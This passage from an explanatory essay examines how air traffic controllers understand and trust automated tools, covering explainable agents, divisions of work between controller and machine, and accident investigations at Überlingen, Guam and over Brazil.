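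Falcon's display was more complete but harder to read. One controller appreciated seeing Falcon's plans for all the other flights, but called it "a lot to interpret". Being able to follow an agent's reasons was not enough for trust. Controllers lost confidence when an agent repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft, and Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust an agent whose behaviour is transparent and safe if it doesn't meet their professional standards. This fits the model of Chen and colleagues, since a display that reveals poor controlling ought to reduce trust.

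The study is small and its findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part. They didn't compare the displays with a version that lacked explanations, and they didn't plant errors for the controllers to find. The controllers were also free to watch and talk, which they would not be while running a sector. The study shows that controllers can criticise an agent's reasoning in their own terms, but not that they would catch more bad proposals by doing so.

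### A full record for training, a sparse display for work

Mallard, another Bluebird agent, gives people one explanation to study and another to see at work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for airspace where aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to each side. When two aircraft approach head-on, for example, Mallard can move each one into the lane on its own right, leaving 7 miles between them.

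Mallard simulates the traffic up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind and pilots' response times and with a loss of radio contact. It sorts each conflict it finds into one of 36 classes by the aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed. Each class has a ranked list of strategies. Mallard tries the first, simulates the whole sector again and deals with any new conflict in the same way. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries the next strategy. It accepts the first plan that keeps every aircraft apart.

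The full record links each conflict to its class, the strategy chosen and the resulting changes to the plan. Instructors and controllers can replay it step by step to learn how Mallard behaves and look for poor choices. The live display shows only the proposed paths, the points at which instructions are due, the instructions awaiting review, and any conflicts, along with suggested solutions. The reasoning is hidden by default, but a controller can call it up. In terms of the three-level model, controllers see the first and third levels while they work and study the second beforehand.

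This looks like a sensible compromise. If a tool made 30 proposals an hour and each explanation took 15 seconds to read, a controller would spend an eighth of every hour reading them. But the split also brings back some of the training that explanations were supposed to make unnecessary, since a controller who has studied many of Mallard's records has learned a good deal about how it works.

Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested them with controllers. In walkthroughs, controllers and instructors found that Mallard's logic broadly resembled their own.

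Even a complete and accurate record can give reasons that are not about traffic. In Mallard's general list of strategies, a descent comes before a climb, so Mallard never tries the climb if the descent works. A controller who asks why it didn't propose a climb might wrongly assume that an aircraft was in the way. A display that highlighted only the surrounding traffic would encourage this mistake.

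### When to ask the controller

When software reaches the limit of what it may do alone, the timing of its message to the controller matters as much as the content. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by the Linköping researchers Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, proposes a design for this situation in a future system where software separates the aircraft while the controller sets goals and coordinates with other sectors. The software would consult the controller early enough to avoid suddenly handing over a problem the controller has not been following.

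In their example, two flights will cross less than 5 miles apart. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly right, but this would take it closer to the next sector than the rules allow. The software has no authority to arrange an exception with that sector's controller. A left turn would be within the rules but longer. The software could prompt the controller to choose left or right, but the controller would have to study the traffic to find the difficulty. Nylin and colleagues prefer to ask the controller whether the flight may go 1.7 miles closer to the boundary than usual, given that there is no conflicting traffic on the other side.

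The software times its question to the controller by working backwards from the deadline for an answer. If the deadline is 10:20 and controllers always get at least three minutes to think, the question must appear by 10:17. If the controller also doesn't want questions more than ten minutes before the deadline, because the traffic may change, the question can appear at any time from 10:10 to 10:17. The software uses eye tracking and the controller's activity on the system to choose a quiet moment in that period. If there isn't one, it makes the left turn without asking.

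This works only because an acceptable second choice exists. If the controller misses a question, the flight travels a few extra miles, and Nylin and colleagues leave critical situations to alarms and back-up systems. They worked through one scripted scenario and did not test the design with controllers. The design also depends on software that can tell when a controller is busy, but a controller who is looking calmly at the display may be working out a difficult problem.

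Nylin and colleagues hope that controllers will not need to understand exactly how the automation works, much as a musician doesn't need to know every detail of the other players' parts. But the controller in their example relies on the software's report of no conflicting traffic across the boundary. To judge how far to trust that report, the controller would need to know what traffic the software can detect there.

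### Learned software and plausible reasons

Explanations are hardest to produce for software that nobody programmed with explicit rules, such as a program trained by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions in a simulation, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually learns which actions lead to higher rewards. Project Bluebird has trained a program this way too, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* uses it as a teaching case for showing that a system is explainable.

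*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) tests a common technique on a much simpler problem. A single simulated aircraft had to cross a square of airspace 40 miles wide without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, it could turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or continue straight. A neural network received six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. It used these to estimate the total future reward for each action, and the aircraft took the action with the highest estimate.

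The explanation was a saliency map, drawn as a bar chart with one bar for each input. The height of a bar showed how much the highest estimate would change if that input changed very slightly. As the aircraft passed the zone, the bars for the zone's coordinates were the tallest. Later, the bar for the distance to the target became the tallest. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the agent's priorities from safety to reaching the target.

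The chart is weak evidence for that explanation, plausible as it is. In the problem Mehmeti and colleagues describe, the no-fly zone never moves, so its coordinates are the same two numbers at every step. The network could have learned to use the aircraft's own position to avoid the middle of the square, without learning what the zone's coordinates mean. A tall bar would then show that the estimate is sensitive to a change the network never encountered in training. Mehmeti and colleagues report no test of whether the charts reflect what the network learned, or of whether controllers find them useful. They plan to add other kinds of explanation, including counterfactual ones, which describe what would have had to be different for the agent to act differently.

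An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Mallard's record is faithful because it lists the steps the program took. The aircraft Falcon identifies as relevant are a fairly faithful explanation, since Falcon uses them to decide which paths to plan together, but they don't show why it chose one set of paths over another. If a controller infers a long-term plan from Hawk's instructions, that explanation makes sense but is false, because Hawk has no such plan.

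Engineers can test some explanations in a simulator. If a tool highlights an aircraft as the reason for a turn, they can remove that aircraft and run the tool again. If the tool still proposes the turn, the highlighted aircraft may not have been the reason. The test isn't conclusive, because two aircraft may each have been enough to require the turn, but engineers can repeat it with different combinations of aircraft removed. Controllers can't do this during a shift, so engineers have to do it before the tool goes into service.

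A controller can decide whether a proposed descent is safe by checking the traffic, and the descent may be safe even if the tool chose it for a strange reason. An unfaithful explanation does more harm when the controller uses it to predict what the tool will do next. For example, a controller who wrongly believes that the tool is tracking a no-fly zone will expect it to respond when the authorities move the zone. A convincing explanation may also lead a busy controller to skip the traffic check.

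### How controllers come to trust a tool

Controllers already work with imperfect tools that explain very little. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators, and talked with 12 controllers and some instructors about the tools they use. One recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged "were never conflicts", so controllers had to become good at picking out the real ones. Another considered a tool right about 90 percent of the time and was careful in situations where it had been wrong before.

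Procter and Rouncefield describe this as learning the contours of trust. Controllers learn where a tool is reliable and where it isn't, rather than trusting or distrusting it as a whole. They learn this partly from their own experience and partly from the tips and warnings of colleagues they regularly work with. The researchers conclude that an AI tool could be useful without being perfect, as long as controllers can recognise its weak areas. They want explanations that help controllers connect an agent's behaviour with the circumstances it occurs in, not just a reason for each separate proposal.

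Their follow-up, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), gives less support to the idea that controllers can manage without knowing how a tool works. It lists several things controllers use to judge a tool's output, including known problem cases, comparison with other tools, training never to rely on tools alone, and "their understanding of how a tool works". It also suggests training in the methods of future agents as well as their limits. The paper doesn't say how detailed the controllers' understanding is, and it may be only a rough idea such as "it uses the instructions we have entered". Even so, controllers evidently use some general knowledge of the tool when judging each new warning.

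To learn from experience, controllers also need to see errors. If a tool is wrong half the time, they will learn its weaknesses within a few shifts. But if it makes 50 proposals in a shift and is wrong once in 10,000, a controller would see one error in about 200 shifts and hear about few from colleagues. The reason on the display might be the only clue to that error, and the controller would notice it only if they were still reading the reasons after thousands of good proposals.

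## Dividing the work so that there is less to know

The fourth answer is to first change how work is divided between the controller and the machine. Training and explanations are meant to supply the knowledge that the existing division requires. A controller who must approve every proposal needs some way to recognise a bad one, even if bad ones are rare. If the machine handles certain aircraft by itself, the controller mainly needs to know which aircraft those are.

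Engineers at the University of Valenciennes in France have studied such divisions since the late 1980s. They called an arrangement vertical if the machine advises and the person acts, and horizontal if each deals with some of the problems directly. They thought that in a vertical arrangement, a tool that offers solutions under time pressure must also justify them, so that the operator can quickly check which is wrong when the two disagree. A horizontal arrangement avoids most of that explaining and checking.

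### Who hands out the conflicts

The Valenciennes group tested a horizontal arrangement called dynamic task allocation, in which work can pass between person and machine during a shift. *Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) describes two experiments with SAINTEX, an expert system that detected conflicts and could resolve the simplest ones, those between two aircraft in level flight. SAINTEX would turn one aircraft aside and later return it to its original heading. The display marked these conflicts in colour and showed SAINTEX's proposed instruction and the latest time at which SAINTEX could take over.

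In the first experiment, nine qualified controllers each worked without help, with SAINTEX under their own direction, and with a program that decided what SAINTEX would do. Traffic was heavy, at 40 to 50 aircraft an hour with about 20 conflicts. The two arrangements with help compare as follows:

| | Controller allocates | System allocates |
|---|---|---|
| How SAINTEX gets a conflict | The controller selects it and passes it on | A program passes it on when the estimated demands on the controller exceed a limit |
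| Whether the controller can change this | Yes, until SAINTEX's deadline | No |
| Controllers whose workload was lowest this way | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Near misses as a share of conflicts | Lower than without help | Apparently the lowest |
| Main drawback | Deciding what to hand over is a second job | The controller cannot overrule a poor solution |

Eight of the nine controllers found working without help the most demanding. Allocation by SAINTEX seems to have been safer, but controllers disliked it. They had less to decide, and they couldn't change an allocation they thought was bad. The difference in safety is suggestive at best, because there were only nine controllers and one run in each condition.

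The second experiment tried to relieve the radar controller of the second job, allocating conflicts. In a French en route sector, a radar controller normally talks to the pilots while a planning controller coordinates with other sectors and looks further ahead. Three pairs of controllers handled about 60 aircraft an hour in an area that combined nine real sectors. The planning controller allocated the conflicts, and in one condition a program made the first choice and displayed its reasons. All the radar controllers preferred to leave allocation to the planning controller, who had more information and had it earlier.

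The radar controllers handed about a third of the traffic to SAINTEX this way, but they kept checking what it did. They compared this to the checks they make on every automatic system they use. They had reason to be careful, because SAINTEX did not account for weather, military zones or the behaviour of pilots. The new division reduced their work, but they still needed to know what SAINTEX was doing.

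### Tasks and functions

SAINTEX and the controllers divided the traffic into problems differently, which caused part of the trouble. Suppose two airliners are converging at 35,000 feet, and a third aircraft will soon have to descend through that altitude nearby. SAINTEX would treat the two airliners as a complete problem. A controller might prefer to deal with all three aircraft together, so handing the two airliners to SAINTEX would split what the controller saw as one problem.

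The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc and Serge Debernard, one of the Valenciennes engineers, concluded from this experience that handing over a whole task, such as resolving a conflict, works well only if person and machine break up the work in the same way. Delegating a function within the controller's own plan, such as calculating a turn or sending it at the right moment, requires less agreement, because the controller has already decided what the problem is and how to solve it.

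The group built its next system, AMANDA, on delegation. Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, explain how it works:

1. A controller groups the aircraft that belong to one problem into a cluster on a shared display.
2. The controller enters a strategy, such as turning one aircraft behind another, without specifying an angle or a time.
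3. A program called STAR calculates the instructions. If its route would bring in another aircraft, it adds that aircraft to the cluster as a warning.
4. The controller accepts the result, changes the strategy or adds a constraint, and can then leave STAR to send the instructions.

The controller doesn't need to know how STAR searches for a route, since the strategy is the controller's own. But it turned out to matter that STAR kept aircraft at least 12 nautical miles apart, when the standard was 6.

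Six controllers, working in three pairs, tried AMANDA with twice the usual number of aircraft. When STAR was available, they entered a strategy or a timed instruction for 75 percent of their clusters. They delegated 63 percent of these to STAR, but let it complete the manoeuvre in only 24 percent of the delegated cases. Often STAR sent the first turn and the controller then returned the aircraft to its route, because STAR's wide margin would have kept it off the route for longer. Debernard and colleagues take this as a sign that controllers were still following the conflicts properly, but it also means that controllers took back a good deal of the work.

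Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control*, report that the conflict alert never sounded during the tests, and that delegation and shared information reduced workload. The workload questionnaires that Debernard and colleagues describe don't support the claim about workload. Compared with working without STAR, workload was not significantly different when the planning controller entered the strategies, and it was significantly higher when the radar controller had to enter them. Controllers have less to learn about the machine, but they have to keep entering their plans into it, which is the induced work that the 1974 American study had predicted.

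### Automating one stage at a time

Designers can also automate just one of the four stages of the work, which range from gathering information to acting. Adaptive automation turns on when the controller is busy and off again when the workload falls.

Perry and colleagues used this kind of switching in their simulation. Eight participants directed aircraft to two airports while watching a gauge. If they began to miss movements of the gauge, which the experimenters took as a sign of overload, the software switched on one kind of help. The experimenters stopped each run three times and asked nine questions about each of the three aircraft that mattered most at that moment.

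Participants scored better on basic perception with the information-gathering aid than with any other aid or with none (p = 0.005 for the overall effect of the type of aid). This aid swept round the display and briefly showed each aircraft's route, speed and destination, which drew attention to the traffic. After an aid switched off, participants also landed more aircraft if it had been gathering or analysing information than if it had been recommending or carrying out actions. Perry and colleagues suggest that participants who had relied on recommendations needed time to return to the mental model they used for manual control.

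The statistics are based on about 240 stops, but all of them came from the same eight people, so it is hard to know how far the pattern would hold for others. The design also shows a drawback of adaptive automation. Controllers have to learn a fixed division only once, but if the division changes with workload, they have to keep track of what the machine is doing, and the changes come when they are busiest.

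### Giving the machine whole flights

All these divisions leave the controller and the machine working on the same aircraft. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) propose dividing the work by flight instead, so that the machine has full control of some aircraft and the controller has full control of the rest. They argue that when each flight's tasks are divided, the machine does its part and the controller then has to check it, which may take as long as finding a solution from scratch. As the machine's share grows, the controller ends up supervising, which is the job Bainbridge warned about. When each has whole flights, the two work in parallel and the controller keeps practising every part of the job on real traffic.

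The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre (MUAC) has chosen this approach. EUROCONTROL, a European air traffic management organisation, runs the centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Peter Hendrickx, its head of air traffic management development, compares two paths in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*. On Path A, engineers automate more and more functions for all traffic, and inevitably pass through a stage where operators monitor a highly automated system that takes little account of their needs. On Path B, engineers fully automate a restricted part of the traffic early on, then gradually enlarge that part. The same choice exists for cars, where a driverless shuttle in its own lane is an example of Path B.

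In Maastricht's project, ARGOS, the restricted part is routine flights, such as an airliner crossing the area at a steady high altitude. MUAC's objectives for the project include fully automated separation in basic situations and support for people's decisions in complex ones. Hendrickx gives a short set of rules for the software. It must keep aircraft at least 5 miles apart now, 6 miles apart a minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead, to allow for growing uncertainty. It should try to send each flight directly to its exit point, let it climb as soon as possible and keep it high for as long as possible. It must also stay within its own airspace and avoid constantly changing its solutions. A controller could learn these rules in a few minutes and use them to predict a lot of what the software does with a routine flight.

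ARGOS does not appear to have reached live traffic. EUROCONTROL's undated *ARGOS Factsheet* presents it as a vision of the centre's next system, which would propose the best solutions to controllers and carry them out by itself only under certain conditions, such as at night. In May 2025, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) described the shared airspace as being in development. Meanwhile, traffic is growing. EUROCONTROL (2026) counted 1,829,242 flights at the centre in 2025, the most since the pandemic. In her outlook for 2026 and beyond, quoted in ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC reports strong performance in 2025*, Peggy Devestel mentioned automation only as one of the new technologies that MUAC wants to explore.

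### De Rooij's experiments

In a dissertation at Delft, De Rooij studied which flights should go to the machine. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with Maastricht controllers. In the first experiment, six controllers worked in a simulator with an initial allocation of flights that they could change. One allocation gave the machine every flight in one sector and the controller every flight in the next. Another mixed the machine's flights with the controller's throughout the airspace.

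Almost all the controllers changed the initial allocation, and most rejected the split by sector, although it is the easiest to remember. They wanted flights that affected each other to stay together. After some practice, they considered the shared airspace acceptable. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* attributes some of their changes to the machine's limited abilities and the little feedback it gave.

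De Rooij then looked for a way to tell which flights are difficult. In one experiment, he had controllers find and resolve conflicts in simplified, static scenes to identify which types of traffic demanded the most thought. This was hard to measure because experienced controllers take shortcuts and do several steps at once. In another experiment, he added a single flight to a snapshot of real traffic and asked controllers to rate how complex that flight was. They had individual preferences, but they reliably identified the most and least complex flights. A flight's complexity depended mostly on whether it might interact with other flights. De Rooij concludes that an allocation scheme may not need to be adjusted for each controller.

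The last and most realistic experiment compared allocating flights by the stream of traffic they belonged to (a flow-based scheme) with allocating them by whether they were likely to affect other flights (an interaction-based scheme). The controllers preferred the interaction-based scheme, which was also slightly more efficient.

This preference complicates the idea that a good division leaves controllers little to know. A controller can memorise a rule about streams of traffic and apply it before a flight arrives. Under the interaction-based scheme, the same daily flight might belong to the machine on Monday and the controller on Tuesday, depending on the other traffic. The controller would have to read the allocation from the display, and might also want to know how the software had predicted the interactions. At least in these experiments, controllers were willing to accept a more complicated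 division if it gave them more sensible groups of aircraft.

Giving the machine only routine flights also saves little work, because controllers already give those flights little attention. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, describe this problem with a 1990s proposal to put flights that needed no action in a separate group. To save more work, the machine would also have to take flights that need active control, but those are the most likely to cross paths with the ones the controller keeps.

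### When the machine's flight meets the controller's

A mixed conflict is a conflict between a flight that the machine controls and one that the controller controls. A sector with 20 aircraft has 190 possible pairs. If the machine takes ten of the aircraft without regard to where they are going, 45 pairs belong entirely to the machine, 45 belong entirely to the controller, and 100 are mixed. Most pairs never come close to each other, but more than half of the possible conflicts are still mixed. Keeping interacting flights under the same control reduces the number of mixed conflicts, which is a good reason for the controllers' preference.

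De Rooij and colleagues set out three ways to deal with the mixed conflicts that remain:

| Arrangement | What the controller must know | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The controller resolves the conflict, or gives the machine the other flight too | That the conflict exists, and what the machine's flight is about to do | The controller has paid little attention to that flight |
| The machine proposes a solution for the controller to approve or veto | Whether the proposal is sound | The arrangement is back in series |
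| The machine moves its own flight around the controller's | That the machine will act, and roughly when | Moving only one aircraft may be inefficient |

The last arrangement appears to demand the least, but only if the controller knows about it and trusts it. For example, the machine might control one of two airliners converging at 35,000 feet while the controller has the other. If the controller tells the pilot to descend to 34,000 feet just as the machine sends its own aircraft down to the same level, the two are again in conflict, though either instruction alone would have worked. To avoid this, the controller has to know which aircraft is expected to move, or see what the machine is about to do before acting. De Rooij concluded from his final experiment that, to reduce mixed conflicts like this one, the machine should be able to give all the instructions that controllers give and should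 follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres about where and how high flights cross the boundary.

People who share a sector this way talk a great deal. Before they built AMANDA, Debernard and colleagues had two radar controllers and a planning controller manage the same traffic together. Each aircraft was assigned to one radar controller, and the other could not instruct it. Six teams took part. Of the exchanges between the radar controllers, 58 percent were volunteered information and only 15 percent were requests. When their views clashed, one controller imposed a solution in 58 percent of cases, accepted the other's in 19 percent, and negotiated in 23 percent. They negotiated mostly about strategy. One team that shared information early had very few clashes, while another that started late was still sorting out differences close to the time of the aircraft conflict.

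To be as good a partner, a machine in the same position would have to volunteer a lot of information at the right time. Debernard and colleagues thought real negotiation was still very difficult to build into software. Today's language models can hold a conversation, but a controller with several aircraft calling may not have time for one.

### Machines that choose as the controller would

Controllers also need to know less if the machine does what they would have done anyway. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst call this strategic conformance. To test it, they had controllers resolve conflicts in a simulator on their own, then later showed them the same conflicts in disguise, with advisories that supposedly came from software. Some advisories actually replayed the controller's own solution, while others showed a colleague's different solution to the same conflict.

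Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but they also rejected some of their own. Every solution came from a qualified controller, so the design separates style from quality. It is less clear why controllers rejected their own solutions. They may distrust any advice that they think comes from a machine, or they may not solve the same problem the same way twice. If they are inconsistent, even automation that perfectly copies a controller's past decisions will sometimes surprise that controller.

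Hilburn, Westin and Borst also worked on the European project MAHALO, which studied whether a tool that learns from data should imitate the controller or explain its advice. The researchers varied how closely the advisories followed each controller's own style and, separately, how much the display explained about them. Neither closer imitation nor fuller explanation was consistently better. Designers therefore can't assume that a tool that imitates its user won't need to give reasons, or that giving reasons will make controllers welcome an unfamiliar solution.

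The question is still open. Unmanned Airspace reports on a three-day simulation for SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, with eight controllers who each had more than ten years' experience. They used a conflict detection tool alone, with advice from software trained on real controllers' decisions, and with advice based on expert judgment. SESAR considered it too early to give results.

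De Rooij, Tisza and Borst consider conformance necessary mainly when the controller and the machine work in series, with the controller having to approve what the machine proposes. It is still useful when they work in parallel. De Rooij and colleagues expect simple rules that mimic controllers to increase acceptance and reduce the need to explain the machine's decisions. A controller can then predict how the machine will handle its flights from knowing how controllers work, as with a colleague in the next sector. The prediction will be wrong if the machine fails in ways that no colleague would, for example by ignoring a storm because it has no weather data. When a controller must approve the proposals, a machine that shares the controller's habits will also tend to make mistakes that the controller doesn't notice.

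### Flights that drop out of the picture

A newcomer could learn a division by flight in a minute if the display shows the machine's aircraft in one colour and the controller's in another. But controllers may then stop following the machine's aircraft. De Rooij and colleagues noticed in their first experiment that controllers seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had delegated, as if they had erased those flights from their mental models.

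In de Rooij and colleagues' plan, the controller remains ultimately responsible for every flight in the sector, including those that the division of work encourages people to ignore, and can take any flight back from the machine at any time. While everything works, the controller only needs to know which flights the machine is handling. To take one back, the controller also needs to know where it is going, what instructions the machine has already given the pilot and what the machine was about to do.

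Perry and colleagues' experiment gives a hint of how serious the loss might be, because automating the action stage came close to dividing the work by flight. The software took full charge of aircraft within 20 miles of the centre of the display. Participants' overall awareness was significantly worse than with the aid that only gathered information, but it was not shown to be worse than under manual control. A fairer test would question working controllers separately about the machine's flights and their own, then make the machine fail.

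For example, the machine might be controlling 12 of the 20 aircraft in a sector when its data link stops working. Two of the 12 will lose separation in five minutes, and the machine had planned to turn one of them a minute from now. On the radar, this pair would look the same as two aircraft that the machine had already made safe. De Rooij and colleagues note that a controller starting a shift takes one or two minutes to build up a first picture of the traffic, with a briefing from the colleague who is leaving. After the failure, the controller would have no colleague to give a briefing, and would also have eight other aircraft to look after. The display would have to provide the briefing, starting with the instructions that the machine had planned but not yet sent.

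Designers could make the handover easier by having the machine resolve conflicts early. Project Bluebird's assessors already expect instructions that stay safe without a follow-up. If the machine in this example had turned the aircraft ten minutes earlier, the controller could have left the pair alone while dealing with the rest.

The time available will also depend on how managers use the labour that the machine saves. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst describe the hope that the same number of staff could handle larger or busier sectors. Maastricht's controllers might then already have as many difficult flights as they can manage when the machine fails and they have to take over the routine ones too.

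## What happened when operators did not know what a function was doing

In some accidents, people did not know that a protective function was missing, or that software had changed something they relied on. A controller whose automated partner loses its data link at least knows that something has failed. The official investigations give some idea of whether operators need to know only which functions are automated and working, or also what those functions do in particular circumstances.

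### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had been cruising at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. The Zurich control centre was responsible for that airspace, and one controller was handling all its traffic.

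The official German account is the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). It explains that Zurich's conflict alert normally had two parts. A visual warning appeared two minutes before aircraft were due to come within 6.5 miles of each other, and an audible one sounded once they had. That night, technicians who were changing the sector boundaries disconnected the main radar computer from the controllers' displays. This put the displays into "fallback mode", which has no visual warning. The audible one survived because the main computer was still running and had its own link to a loudspeaker. If the computer had failed, the displays would have been in the same fallback mode with no warning of either kind. (This is the sort of hidden difference that Heymann and Degani's formal test would pick out.)

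| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:13 to 21:18 | Technicians put the displays into fallback mode |
| About 21:15 | The second controller leaves to rest |
| 21:23 | Technicians switch off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres |
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew first calls Zurich, about 64 miles from the Boeing |
| About 21:33:00 | The visual warning would have appeared |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment for a normal descent to preserve separation |
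| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Collision avoidance systems tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:00 | The audible warning sounds, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The controller knew he was in fallback mode and remembered that it raised the minimum separation from 5 miles to 7, but he did not know that it removed the visual warning. Nothing on the display indicated this, and the system manager had not mentioned it. The controller had not read the written instructions, but the BFU considered that relatively unimportant because they did not state this explicitly either. Most of the Zurich controllers the BFU interviewed were also unsure what they lost in fallback mode.

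The controller lacked one piece of knowledge about allocation, that one function had stopped working. He could not work this out from the name of the mode because he had not learned which functions went with it. A message reading "visual conflict alert off" would have been enough, without his knowing how technicians had wired the computers together.

Such a message would not have restored the warning. The BFU points out that having an alert available should not change how controllers separate traffic, though a controller who knows it is missing may be more cautious. The message would probably have been most useful at about 21:15, when the two controllers could have decided to stay together. By 21:33, the remaining controller was busy with a late arrival at Friedrichshafen. He was moving between two workstations whose displays had different scales and trying to telephone the airport on a faulty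 backup line.

He would also have needed to know how the warning system behaved to judge how much protection remained. The audible warning still worked, but it sounded only once, and only after the aircraft were within 6.5 miles of each other. They were closing at just over 700 knots, so they covered that distance in about 33 seconds. A controller who knew only that the warning still worked might have found that reassuring, but he would not have relied on it if he had also known these limits.

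Another automated function then intervened without the controller knowing. The airliners' collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb just as he finished telling them to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. No equipment relayed the TCAS instructions to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds later, but the controller did not hear them because another aircraft was calling on his second frequency. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend and thought he had solved the problem. The BFU concluded that his late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. It also found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

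The controller needed to know that TCAS was directing the Boeing at that moment. Detailed knowledge of how TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent would not have told him this.

The BFU named two immediate causes: controllers did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS instruction. It also blamed inconsistent international rules about TCAS, and managers who had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. It listed the missing visual warning as a finding but not as a cause. It recommended that maintenance procedures state the effects on operations and that Zurich always have at least two controllers on active duty.

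### Guam, 1997

The warning had been missing for two and a half years on the Pacific island of Guam, compared with about a quarter of an hour in Zurich. In Guam's case, the organisation responsible had a report on file that mentioned the missing warning.

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, was approaching Guam's airport at night on 6 August 1997 when it flew into a hill about 3 miles short, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), describes the minimum safe altitude warning system. A computer on the ground compares each aircraft's altitude with the terrain and alerts the controller if the aircraft is, or soon will be, too low.

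When the FAA installed the system at Guam in 1990, it covered everything within 55 miles of the radar. Controllers found that it gave too many false warnings, so in February 1995 the FAA began using new software that suppressed every warning within 54 miles. This left a ring one mile wide, far from the runway and covering less than 4 percent of the original area. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre had reportedly agreed to the change as a temporary measure, but nobody documented the agreement.

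FAA inspectors noted the suppression in July 1995, but only as an "informational" item that required no action. Their report stated that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots about it, but investigators could not find one. The inspectors' next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention the suppression.

In a simulation after the accident, the original settings produced a warning 64 seconds before impact. The crew had already changed to the airport tower's frequency, so the approach controller would have had to pass the warning to the tower, which would then have had to tell the crew. The NTSB judged that 64 seconds was long enough. A separate warning system for the controller's long-range radar was working, but it used a simpler calculation and produced only a visual alert, about 6 seconds before the crash.

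It is less clear whether knowing about the suppression would have changed what the controller did. The NTSB does not attribute his mistakes to a belief that the warning was on. He did not keep watching the aircraft after handing it to the tower, as he was required to do whether or not software was also monitoring it. He said he had been busy with other duties, but the recordings contain no radio or telephone activity from 21 seconds before the crash until more than a minute after it. The NTSB concluded that following procedures might have prevented the accident or made it less severe.

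Managers most needed the knowledge because they could have had the settings corrected. They had been told that the warning was suppressed but did not treat this as a fault. Such a report can achieve little, as another case at Guam showed. Airport towers were supposed to get their own audible warnings after the accident, and an FAA representative told the NTSB in September 1999 that Guam's tower was receiving them. The tower had the equipment but was receiving no warnings, because the approach controllers' system did not transfer responsibility for the aircraft's data to the tower. The FAA confirmed this two weeks later and soon fixed it.

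Elsewhere in the United States, nobody seems to have known about some of the gaps. FAA aircraft tested the warnings at 23 sites and found an area at Florence, South Carolina, where the software suppressed them without anyone realising. At other facilities, staff had entered heights above the ground instead of the heights above sea level that the software required, which in two cases put the warning altitudes hundreds of feet too low. Finding these errors required testing, and controllers could not have found them by studying the algorithm, because the program was running as configured.

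The NTSB put most of the blame on the crew. The captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach, and the other two crew members had not effectively checked him. The captain's fatigue, the airline's training, and the FAA's suppression of the warning and poor management of the system also contributed.

The crew also had trouble with a function that was out of service. The glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, was off for repairs. The captain mentioned this in his briefing, yet the crew later discussed whether the glideslope was working. An FAA engineer testified that stray radio signals can briefly make the cockpit instrument appear to receive a glideslope. The crew had been correctly told that the glideslope was off, but if that happened here, they also needed to know how the instrument behaves when the glideslope is off to dismiss what they saw.

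### Brazil, 2006

On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 operated by the Brazilian airline Gol collided with a Legacy business jet over the Amazon at 37,000 feet. All 154 people on the 737 died, and the damaged Legacy landed safely. The controllers' software was working as designed when it changed a number on their displays before the collision.

Each aircraft's label showed two altitudes in hundreds of feet. The left was the altitude its transponder reported, and the right was normally the altitude a controller had cleared it to fly. The Legacy was at 37,000 feet, but its flight plan requested 36,000 feet after Brasília. As the Flight Safety Foundation explains, the software replaced the cleared altitude with the requested one about two minutes before the aircraft reached the point where it was planned to change altitude. The label changed from "370=370" to "370=360", although no controller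 had told the Legacy to descend.

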